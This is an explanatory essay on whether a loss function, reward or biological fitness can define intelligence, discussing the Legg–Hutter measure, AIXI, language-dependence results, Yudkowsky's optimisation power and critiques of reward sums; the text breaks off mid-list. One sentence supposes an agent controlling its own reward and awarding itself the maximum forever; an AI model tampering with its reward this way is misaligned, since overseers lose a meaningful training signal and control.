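# Can a loss function or biological fitness define intelligence?

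## What would it mean for a function to define intelligence?

Intelligence has no agreed definition. According to Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions by 2007, and only 56 percent of the AI researchers and engineers in a 2018 survey agreed with the most popular of nine candidates.

Some proposals tie intelligence to a number. For a machine, the number might be the error in its predictions or the reward it collects; for a living thing, it might be its expected contribution to later generations. The idea is attractive because the intelligent things we know are organisms, which natural selection shaped, and machines, which people trained to do well by such a number. Perhaps intelligence is just doing well by a number of this kind.

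### Losses, rewards and fitness

An objective function is any rule that assigns an outcome a number for how good or bad it is. Examples include a golfer's stroke count and a firm's annual profit. Raschka, in *What is the difference between a cost function and a loss function*, uses the term broadly to cover the error that a statistical model minimises, the total reward that an agent maximises and the score that guides an evolutionary algorithm. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) uses objective functions to distinguish learning from other kinds of change. Wear and tear also changes a robot over time, but only learning improves its performance as measured by some objective function.

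A loss function is an objective that scores error, so lower is better. Language models give the most familiar example. Such a model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. During training the text comes from documents that people have already written, so the document itself supplies the right answer. The loss on one word, according to lecture slides from Vassar College (2025), is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next:

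loss = −ln p(correct word)

If the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22, because the natural logarithm of 0.8 is about −0.22. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.01 it is 4.61, and at 1 it is zero (Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*). The loss rises steeply as the probability given to the correct word approaches zero. The average loss over all the tokens in a text is the model's cross-entropy loss, also known as its log-perplexity. For a text of two tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the average would be 0.46.

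Training uses this number directly. A program works out how to adjust each of the model's internal settings so that the loss falls a little, makes the adjustments, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. This is a human-readable loss because people chose the rule for calculating it, and anyone can write that rule down and inspect it.

Reward is a number that an agent receives as it acts, and here more is better. In Gershman's simplest case the agent gets 1 on reaching a goal and 0 everywhere else. The usual objective is the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

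value = expected total of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9 and the task ends at the goal, an agent that arrives after three steps scores 0.73 and one that takes five steps scores 0.59. The formula thus favours the quicker route, though nobody told the agent to hurry.

Biological fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or type to later generations, in a given environment. Take two types of an organism that reproduces without sex and dies after breeding. Type A leaves 1.1 offspring on average and type B leaves 1.0, and each begins with half the population. After one generation A's share is 1.1 / (1.1 + 1.0), or about 52 percent. After t generations it is

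share of A = 1.1ᵗ / (1.1ᵗ + 1.0ᵗ)

After ten generations, 1.1ᵗ is about 2.59, so A makes up 2.59 / 3.59, or 72 percent, of the population. After fifty generations, it makes up more than 99 percent. This calculation ignores chance and assumes that the environment stays the same. How fast A takes over depends only on the ratio of the two types' offspring numbers. If the types left 0.55 and 0.50 offspring instead, A would take over at the same pace while the whole population shrank towards extinction.

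The arithmetic doesn't include how A gets its extra tenth of an offspring, so a thicker seed coat would count the same as a better memory.

In an evolutionary algorithm, a programmer writes a fitness function, and the program uses it to score every candidate, delete the worst and breed replacements from the best. Evolution in nature works without anyone writing or calculating a score. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) therefore denies that natural selection optimises a reward or minimises a loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by contrast, treats evolution as selecting, to a first approximation, for the objective of inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* goes furthest in merging the two vocabularies, describing reproductive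 fitness as a slow "outer" loss that trains and constrains a faster kind of learning inside it. Biologists and philosophers still dispute what fitness is, but in practice a training program computes the loss to decide what to change, whereas a biologist estimates fitness from outside a process that would have happened anyway.

### The either/or argument

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comes close to the thought that these two standards exhaust the field. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, contrasts two "optimization pressures". Natural selection made animals, in a dangerous world where failing at a task can mean death. Language models came from the imitation of human text, then from rewards for solving problems, and then from the approval of users. Karpathy does not go on to say that intelligence is success under one pressure or the other. The full argument is a reconstruction, and it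 might run like this:

1. Every intelligence we know belongs either to an organism or to a trained machine.
2. Natural selection produced the intelligence of organisms by favouring fitness. Training produced the intelligence of machines by improving their score on an objective that people wrote down.
3. So every intelligence we know arose through success by one of these two standards.
4. Intelligence consists in the kind of success through which it arose.
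5. So to be intelligent is to succeed by one standard or the other.

The factual steps are mostly sound. There is no rival account for organisms. *The Selfish Machine*, following Richard Dawkins, calls natural selection the only known natural mechanism that can bring about functional complexity. For machines, step 1 oversimplifies slightly. Programmers once wrote chess programs largely by hand, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the paper in which Legg and Hutter set out their own measure, observes that chess reduces in large part to brute-force search. If such a program counts as intelligent, then something can be intelligent without having evolved or been trained. A defender can deny that the program is intelligent, or trace it back through its programmers to natural selection. But the second reply proves too much, since it would also trace every language model back to natural selection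 and make the "or" redundant.

The two routes are also less independent than they appear in the argument. Karpathy calls language models a first contact with another kind of mind, but a muddled one because they still draw on what humans have made. In an interview that Willison quotes, he says they are trained to imitate humans and the data humans have put on the internet. Step 3 therefore rests on only two cases, one of them in large part a copy of the other's output, which is weak evidence for a conclusion about intelligence in general.

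Even if steps 1 to 3 are true without exception, the argument still depends on step 4, and nobody would accept a similar step in other subjects. For example, every diamond formed either in nature or in a factory, but it doesn't follow that being a diamond means having come from one or the other. A diamond is carbon in a particular crystal arrangement, so a jeweller can test a stone without knowing where it came from, and a diamond made by some third method would still be a diamond.

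Step 4 looks more plausible than it should because a phrase like "intelligence comes down to fitness" can mean three different things. The first is that the function *produced* the intelligence, which is a claim about history and needs historical evidence. The second is that the function *measures* the intelligence, so that better scores go with more of it. This correlation could hold for some range of creatures or machines and fail outside it. The third is that intelligence *consists in* scoring well on the function, so that whatever scores well is intelligent for that reason and nothing else about it matters. Only the third claim is a definition, and a single clear counterexample is enough to refute it.

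An exam can lead pupils to learn a subject and measure what they have learned without defining what it is to know the subject. Pupils learn chemistry because an exam is coming, and the exam then measures fairly well how much they have learned. But knowing chemistry is not the same as passing the exam, since a pupil can pass by cheating. Deery, in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, claims that the survival needs of evolved species are what most fundamentally shape their intelligence and also what ought to measure it. These claims could both be true without survival needs defining intelligence.

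We may not learn much about an intelligent system from the function that produced it. Gershman grants that all biological intelligence arose from natural selection, but adds in a footnote that this is not very helpful in practice for finding the principles that make behaviour intelligent. He also doubts that any single ultimate objective, including reproductive fitness, covers every kind of intelligence. *Risks from Learned Optimization* points out that the objective in the human brain differs from the one evolution selected for.

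Someone could still deliberately define intelligence by a measure of it. The psychologist Edwin Boring did this with IQ tests when he held that intelligence is simply what the tests test. According to Chen, Boring admitted that this definition was narrow but accepted it because it gave research a rigorous starting point. A defender of loss or fitness can likewise stipulate that "intelligence" will from now on mean a good score. This is legitimate, but it changes the argument, because the origins of brains and language models no longer support the definition, and the defender has to justify the stipulated concept in some other way.

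### Too weak and too strong

A definition of intelligence is too weak if it includes things that aren't intelligent, and too strong if it excludes things that are. Fitness is too weak. Aeon's *why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* notes that grasses have flourished in very different environments across the world without planning. Boring's definition is too strong, because it excludes infants, people who cannot read, and every cat and dog. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this second error when they required that a definition not depend on particular senses, goals or hardware, whether silicon or neurons.

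A definition can be both too broad and too narrow. Chen imagines defining intelligence by how fast someone runs 100 metres, which would include unintelligent people who run fast and exclude intelligent people who don't.

Defining intelligence as either low loss on a written objective or high biological fitness can fix a definition that is too strong, but not one that is too weak. Low loss alone is too strong a condition because it excludes crows, which have never trained on a written objective. High fitness alone may also be too strong, since language models have no offspring. Joining the two conditions with "or" admits both crows and language models. But it also admits everything that met either condition alone, including every grass with high fitness. So if either condition is too weak, the combined definition is too weak too.

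A possible answer is that grasses *are* slightly intelligent. Vastola (2025) argues in *What is intelligence?* that intelligence comes in degrees, accepts that even single cells have some, and sees no use in drawing a line between intelligent and unintelligent things. This makes some counterexamples less convincing. The objection that the definition is too weak then becomes that it gives high scores to things with very little intelligence. It is easy to accept that a grass has a trace of intelligence, but much harder to accept that a grass can rank above a crow because it leaves more descendants.

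### Carnap's four tests

Some people doubt that the word "intelligence" needs defining. Vastola reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who compares AI with early aviation. The Wright brothers went from gliders to long powered flights without settling what flying is, and onlookers could see the improvement for themselves. Vastola finds this reasonable, but still thinks a working definition helps to separate the questions one can act on from the ones one cannot. Even if Sohl-Dickstein is right, the either/or argument concludes with a definition of intelligence, so it is fair to ask how good that definition is.

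The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a way to judge definitions in 1950, while trying to make the concept of probability precise. He called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he held that a replacement can only be better or worse for a purpose, rather than simply correct, and that it can meet each of four tests to a greater or lesser degree. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) applies the tests to definitions of AI, and Chen adapts them for comparing people with machines.

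*Similarity to ordinary use* requires that the new concept can be used in most of the cases where people used the old one, but the two can differ considerably. For example, biology improved when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

*Exactness* requires rules of use that leave little room for interpretation. Chen adds that the key words should mean the same thing for humans and machines. "Memory" does not, because one can install more of it in a computer but not in a person.

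*Fruitfulness* is the power to support general laws. The signs Chen looks for are that the property is practical to test for and that better test results go with better performance outside the test.

*Simplicity* comes last, and mainly breaks ties.

The tests conflict with one another. Temple University's *A General Theory of Intelligence* notes that an exact and simple definition of an everyday word tends to depart from what people meant by it, while strict loyalty to everyday meaning leaves a theory too uncertain to be fruitful. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the speed of solving 1,000 equations, which is exact and simple but nothing like the ordinary idea. He argues that a satisfactory definition may do worse on one test in order to do better on another, but must not fail badly on any of the four.

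Peter Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary wording is vague. Strawson has a point about intelligence, since someone who asks whether a language model is intelligent may fairly complain that a loss of 0.22 doesn't answer the question. The similarity test is meant to limit this problem by requiring the new definition to stay close to the ordinary meaning.

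Chen applies the tests to six definitions, including reward maximisation and adaptation to an environment. Both do very well on simplicity. He rates reward maximisation lower on similarity because it would favour greedy agents, such as a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two. This is unconvincing, because the usual objective also counts future reward. If the wait is a single step, two marshmallows later are worth more than one now whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5. His other objection is stronger, since a high total reward does not show whether the agent foresaw the result or reached it by chance. Fruitfulness is a bigger problem for reward maximisation, because a machine playing a puzzle game may pursue only the score while a person gives up some points for fun, so the same score does not measure the same thing in both.

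Chen understands adaptation in living things as gaining an advantage in survival or reproduction, which makes it close to fitness. He finds it "too broad" to define intelligence, because bacteria adapt, some viruses infect several host species, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure. It is also impossible to list every environment in which to test a creature. Chen says successful adaptation is more the result of intelligence than its definition. If he is right, adaptation can be evidence of intelligence without defining it, just as a good exam mark is evidence of knowledge.

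Chen does not test a definition that joins the two standards with "or". Such a definition keeps the breadth of the fitness standard, but it is less simple because it needs two unrelated clauses. It also has a problem with fruitfulness that neither standard has alone. We can compare models by their loss on the same text, and types by their fitness in the same environment, but no rule converts an average loss of 0.22 into a number of offspring. A crow and a language model could therefore both count as intelligent under the definition, with no way to tell which is more intelligent.

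## How is intelligence defined as success at a stated objective?

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) proposed a single scale of intelligence for any agent, whether a monkey or a new learning algorithm, and they defended it at length a year later in *Universal Intelligence*. On this scale, an agent's intelligence is a weighted average of its success at collecting reward in every environment that a computer could simulate.

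### The Legg–Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* starts from ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, and picks out what they share. An intelligent individual deals with an environment outside itself. It succeeds there, which implies that it has a goal. It also learns, which implies that it did not already know everything about the environment. The resulting informal definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

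The definition in *Universal Intelligence* does not mention reasoning, planning or abstract thought. The paper treats intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and allows that a machine might produce the same effect with capacities that humans lack. Only the results count, which troubles critics such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who find the formula too weak.

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter let the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the environment sends the next observation and reward. This produces a history:

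o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

An agent, written π, is any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, written μ, is any rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. In one example from *Universal Intelligence*, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up on 64 percent of throws, and an intelligent player will notice this and switch to guessing two heads.

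An agent needs some way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to that one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude agents without language, such as cats. Legg and Hutter therefore give the agent a single number, the reward, which indicates only how good its present situation is. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward depends on the environment, just as a trainer can use the same treats to teach a dog to sit or to fetch. Specifying an environment therefore also specifies the goal.

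With a single reward signal, a low total doesn't show whether an agent was unable to do the task or never worked out what the task was. *Universal Intelligence* also acknowledges that in people the judgement of good and bad happens inside the agent, as when a hot stove causes pain. But an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, so in the formula the environment supplies the reward.

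The next step is to add up the rewards, and here it matters when one stops counting. *Universal Intelligence* compares a steady agent, which soon earns 0.9 on every turn, with an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 turns and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the steady agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. After 1,000 turns the steady agent has about 900 and the explorer 936. A discount factor γ would settle which is better, but each value of γ would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter avoid this by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Whether early or late rewards matter more is then a fact about each environment, and the agent's value there is simply

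V(π, μ) = expected total of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which is at most 1

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

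The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, which is therefore 2^−K(μ). An environment with a one-bit description has a weight of 1/2, and one with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. A complex environment can still be easy, because it may give full reward whatever the agent does.

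An agent's score, written Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Scoring an agent across many environments partly answers Chen's complaint that a high reward may come from luck. *Universal Intelligence* describes a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the man will shoot anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and survive, and so do better in that one environment. But in most simple environments, a pattern that has held twelve times will hold again, so the sensible player scores higher overall.

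The formula ranks simple agents in a plausible order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of its observations, actions and rewards, then repeating the best action 90 percent of the time and acting at random otherwise. Looking further ahead raises the score again, although foresight isn't part of the definition. *Universal Intelligence* describes a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns none, but sliding down earns sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward climbs only by chance, while one that considers the next two climbs on purpose.

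It is less clear where people would rank. *Universal Intelligence* leaves open the possibility that some learning algorithms could outscore humans, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. That result would be awkward under Carnap's test of similarity to ordinary use.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Υ. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can work out K for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI and nobody can calculate Υ exactly. *Universal Intelligence* accepts this limit and compares it to one in the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, though no finite set of tests can look for every pattern. A researcher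 could still estimate Υ by testing an agent on a large sample of environments.

### A specialist and a generalist

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist does very well in the simplest and badly in the other two, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | Description | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
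|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.5125. The generalist scores 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.525, so it is slightly more intelligent. The specialist's score depends heavily on what it is good at. If it earned the same three rewards in the opposite order, so that it excelled in C, it would score only 0.2125.

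Now suppose we describe the same environments in another programming language, in which A still takes 1 bit but B takes 3 and C takes 4. The weights become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625. The specialist now scores 0.481 and the generalist 0.4125, so the specialist counts as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

### Does the score depend on the language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *Universal Intelligence* argues that this dependence is limited, because any such machine can simulate any other using a translator program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. But in the small case, the ranking reversed even though no description grew by more than one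 bit. A translator of 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of language. For an AIXI built for one language, one can construct an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. There is a language in which this environment has 99.9 percent of the weight. In that language, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

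The same method can give almost any agent a high intelligence score. To favour an agent that does nothing, Leike and Hutter would use an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts and gives no reward after that. With enough weight on that environment, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

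This problem affects prediction less. If a system uses simplicity weights to predict a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, changing the language changes its number of mistakes by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that AIXI can have no such guarantee. The difference arises because a predictor learns the right answer after every guess, while an agent learns only the consequences of the actions it takes. An agent that starts out wrongly expecting a bad outcome from some action may never try it, and so never correct the error. A definition of intelligence based on prediction loss is therefore less vulnerable to a bad choice of language than one based on reward.

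Legg and Hutter admitted from the start that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, and suggested allowing only very simple machines. They expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though it could matter for agents simpler than the machine itself. This is reasonable, but the 2015 results show that it needs an argument about which machines are acceptable.

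Leike and Hutter prove that no agent earns more than another in every computable environment. For any agent, one can build an environment that rewards its particular habits and punishes every departure from them. We therefore can't show that one agent beats another in every language, whatever the weights, by showing that it earns more in every environment.

Others have looked for a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to identify one by how easily other machines can simulate it, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard.

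Requiring short translators may not exclude the bad cases. Leike and Hutter calculate the translator lengths for their own rigged machines. One such machine makes AIXI follow a chosen policy as long as it expects the policy to earn at least 0.001 of the maximum reward. That machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. A limit on translator length would therefore more easily exclude machines rigged for complicated policies than machines rigged for simple ones.

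The measure can still be useful. A decathlon also needs a table for converting times and distances into points, and once the organisers have fixed the table, the result is not a matter of opinion. But the organisers need a reason for choosing their table, just as anyone who fixes a language needs a reason for choosing it. One possible reason is that we care about success in our own world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better here than AIXI, and that no one would want to ride in a car that AIXI drove. Weighting environments by how often they occur on Earth would reflect our concern with success here, but it would give up the aim of a measure that favours no particular place or species.

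### Why not weight everything equally?

Using equal weights to avoid the choice would make the definition empty, even if there were only finitely many objectives. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and an objective function gives each a score of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. One search method tries A and then B, and another tries A and then C. Each method finds a 1 under six of the eight functions, and no other way of choosing two options does better.

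In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible objective functions on a finite set of options, every search method that never tries an option twice does equally well. This is one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. It holds because, when all functions count equally, the scores of the options already tried give no information about the scores of the rest.

The tie breaks when some functions count more than others. Suppose A and B are similar options, and functions that give them the same score count three times as much as functions that don't. Trying A and then B now succeeds 62.5 percent of the time, while trying A and then C succeeds 75 percent. If A fails, B probably will too, so C is the better second choice.

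Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. *Universal Intelligence* replies that the theorem does not apply, because the Legg–Hutter measure does not weight environments equally. The reply is correct, but it shows how much the measure depends on its weights. Any definition of intelligence as success across many objectives has to weight some objectives more than others, and success cannot determine those weights.

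### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, put forward a different measure in 2008. In *Optimization* he starts from outcomes instead of rewards. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by how much the agent prefers them. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divide by the total number:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

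*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation power. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. A working car represents an enormous number of bits, because almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a vehicle.

Yudkowsky uses a ranking because he wants to compare agents with different goals, and their utilities cannot be compared directly. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* notes that adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, does not change what the agent prefers. One agent's average utility may therefore be higher than another's only because the two are on different scales.

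Using the measure requires knowing what the agent prefers. The economist Robin Hanson observed in a comment on *Optimization* that almost any behaviour could count as optimising something. For example, if repeated flips of a coin produce a jumbled order of heads and tails, perhaps the coin "preferred" that order. Yudkowsky's answer is to infer the preferences from part of the evidence and see whether they help to predict the rest. Preferences inferred from a chess program's past games help to predict that it will win the next one, but a preference inferred from the coin's past flips doesn't help to predict later flips.

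The measure also needs a way of counting outcomes, which raises the problem of weights again. Because simple counting fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the probability of doing equally well by default, for example if the agent did nothing. The number of bits then depends on the choice of default. A commenter there points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that any sensible measure has to reflect this.

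The number of bits can also fail to match a task's difficulty. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Toby compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, yet a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the output must be a sound file of a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, though it seems to need more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the short program at once, and that someone guessing blindly would find it harder than the second. That is true, but seeing the short program at once is the sort of thing we call intelligent, and the bit count leaves it out.

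### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not optimisation power alone, so an intelligent agent must hit small targets in many different fields without using too many resources. A commenter on *Optimization* noted that if resources do not count, the best method is usually to try every option. Natural selection would also look highly intelligent, because it has produced butterflies, which human engineers cannot, even though it took billions of years and an immense number of trials. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

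Legg and Hutter had taken the opposite view, that efficiency is worth having but separate from intelligence. They argued in *Universal Intelligence* that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The rat is a good counterexample to simply dividing performance by resources, but it does not show that resources are irrelevant. For example, we would think less of a chess player who needed a thousand years for each move. François Chollet later made a kind of efficiency central to his definition of intelligence.

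Hanson raised two objections to Yudkowsky's proposal. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, he asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and political power, which also help people to achieve unlikely goals. He also thought dividing by resources made little sense, and suggested a production function instead. Economists use production functions to describe how output depends on inputs, such as how a harvest depends on land, labour and fertiliser. For a mind, the function would describe how performance on a given task depends on computing power, memory, time and the mind's own features. One could then ask how much performance improves when only one input increases. This would at least separate a clever agent from a rich one, although someone would still have to decide which features count as intelligence.

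An example from *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* shows that Hanson was right about division. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, so they tie, but an 80-bit target is about a trillion times harder to hit by chance than a 40-bit one. A blind guesser that could make and check one guess per operation would reach about 40 bits with a trillion guesses and only about 41 with two trillion. After a single guess, it would average about 1.4 bits per operation, a far better ratio than either mind's.

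Yudkowsky conceded that his division was naive. He allowed that intelligence might have only a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs cannot be ranked. But he doubted that production functions would be much of an improvement. Economists can compare unlike inputs and outputs because markets price them, whereas an essay and the memories that went into it have no common unit. Relying on market prices also assumes that somebody has already valued things intelligently. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* adds that what employers pay for a high IQ reflects only differences among humans, and would not help to compare a human with a chimpanzee.

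### How far this is from low loss

Under all of these proposals, intelligence requires much more than low loss on one task. If we treat a task as an environment that gives more reward for less error, it contributes a single term, usually a tiny one, to the Legg–Hutter sum. If the shortest description of chess took 100 bits, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰ to an agent's score. For Yudkowsky, success at one task shows optimisation in only one field, and we still have to account for the resources used. For Hanson, it is one point on a curve, the output a system produced with the inputs it had.

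Most losses are computed on a fixed set of examples, so a guess has no effect on what comes next. *Universal Intelligence* regards such tests as too limited, since success in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". In the Legg–Hutter framework, an agent's actions affect what happens next, and the rewards it receives while it is still learning count toward its score.

Replacing "low loss on a written objective" with the Legg–Hutter measure, Υ, would not save the either/or argument. Υ is still a written objective, since it fits on one line and anyone can inspect it. But the argument relied on the claim that intelligence consists in the kind of success that produced it, and success at Υ has not produced anything. Nobody can calculate Υ, so nobody has trained a machine on it. Engineers trained their machines on much narrower objectives, and low loss on those does not guarantee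 that the machines will do well across many environments.

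## Is that definition too weak even for an insect?

In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim that the Legg–Hutter formula is too weak to describe the intelligence of an insect. They also claim that no machine can meet a stronger definition. These claims are independent, because a definition could be too weak even if machines turned out to be very intelligent, and it could be a good definition even if no machine ever met it.

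### The case against the formula

Landgrebe and Smith require an agent to sense and act in an open environment, meaning the world around us. They therefore count a self-driving car as an agent, but not an assembly-line robot or a driverless airport train. They conclude that any definition of intelligence must require the ability to cope with natural surroundings, because a machine without it would be less intelligent than the most primitive organisms.

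They then argue that the formula leaves out perception, which is active and directed. A predator watches its prey and follows it, and what the predator sees depends on where it looks. They call the formula's environment, μ, a "static variable" that captures none of this.

They also object to adding up rewards step by step, because rewards in nature are erratic and depend on more than the present situation. They hold that no such sum could mimic even a fruit fly's rewards. As further evidence, they note that neural networks trained on rewards do not adapt to natural surroundings the way ants or termites do when they colonise a house.

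### Is the environment static?

The rule μ is fixed, like the rules of chess, but what happens under it keeps changing because each observation and reward can depend on everything the agent has done and seen so far. So it is unfair to call the environment static, and the formula can describe a predator that has to look for its prey.

Suppose a mouse hides behind one of two bushes, and a cat can either pounce at once or use a turn to look first. A correct pounce earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one ends the hunt with nothing. If the cat pounces at once, its expected reward is 0.5. If looking always reveals the right bush but gives the mouse a 10 percent chance of escaping, the expected reward for looking first is 0.9. The cat raises its expected reward by directing its own perception, although the formula has no term for perception.

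The formula rewards the results of looking without describing how looking works, as Legg and Hutter intended. Landgrebe and Smith could object to that omission, but it makes the definition too weak only if an agent could score well without active perception, and they give no example of such an agent.

They also describe the standard view as success in a given environment at minimum computational cost, which is not what the formula measures.

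### Can a sum of rewards describe a fruit fly?

The objection to adding up rewards has better support, some of it from researchers who work on reward-based learning. These researchers often use Markov rewards, also called state-based rewards, which depend only on the agent's present state and action, not on how it got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

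One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state is just the agent's position, a step north from a given square earns the same reward whether the previous step was north or east. So no state-based reward can rank the four straight-line policies above all the others.

In another example, an agent has two actions and must use each of them in exactly one of two states. Picture an agent that goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a green button. It should press red in one room and green in the other, and either way round will do. Let R₁ and G₁ be the total rewards from always pressing red or always pressing green in room 1, and R₂ and G₂ the same for room 2. The four policies then earn

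right: R₁ + G₂ and G₁ + R₂

wrong: R₁ + R₂ and G₁ + G₂

The two right policies together earn the same total as the two wrong ones, R₁ + G₁ + R₂ + G₂. So whatever the rewards are, the right policies can't both earn more than either of the wrong ones.

Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in batches of 200, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. Nearly every batch contained tasks that no state-based reward could express, and these became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

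*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the problem to other tasks, including those that involve risk. For example, a bird might need ten seeds a day to survive the night. One patch of ground always yields ten, while another yields none or twenty with equal probability. A reward of 1 per seed makes the patches equally good, but on the second patch the bird has an even chance of dying on the first night.

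These results support the critics less than they seem to, because the Legg–Hutter formula does not require state-based rewards. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one. An environment could also reward moving in a straight line, pressing different buttons in the two rooms, or having ten seeds by nightfall. Abel and colleagues left rewards that depend on history to later work.

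Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took up that case. They begin with an agent's preferences among whole histories, and among gambles between histories, and ask when rewards can represent them. Four standard axioms of rational choice are enough:

- The agent can compare any two prospects, even if only to find them equally good.
- Its preferences do not go round in a circle.
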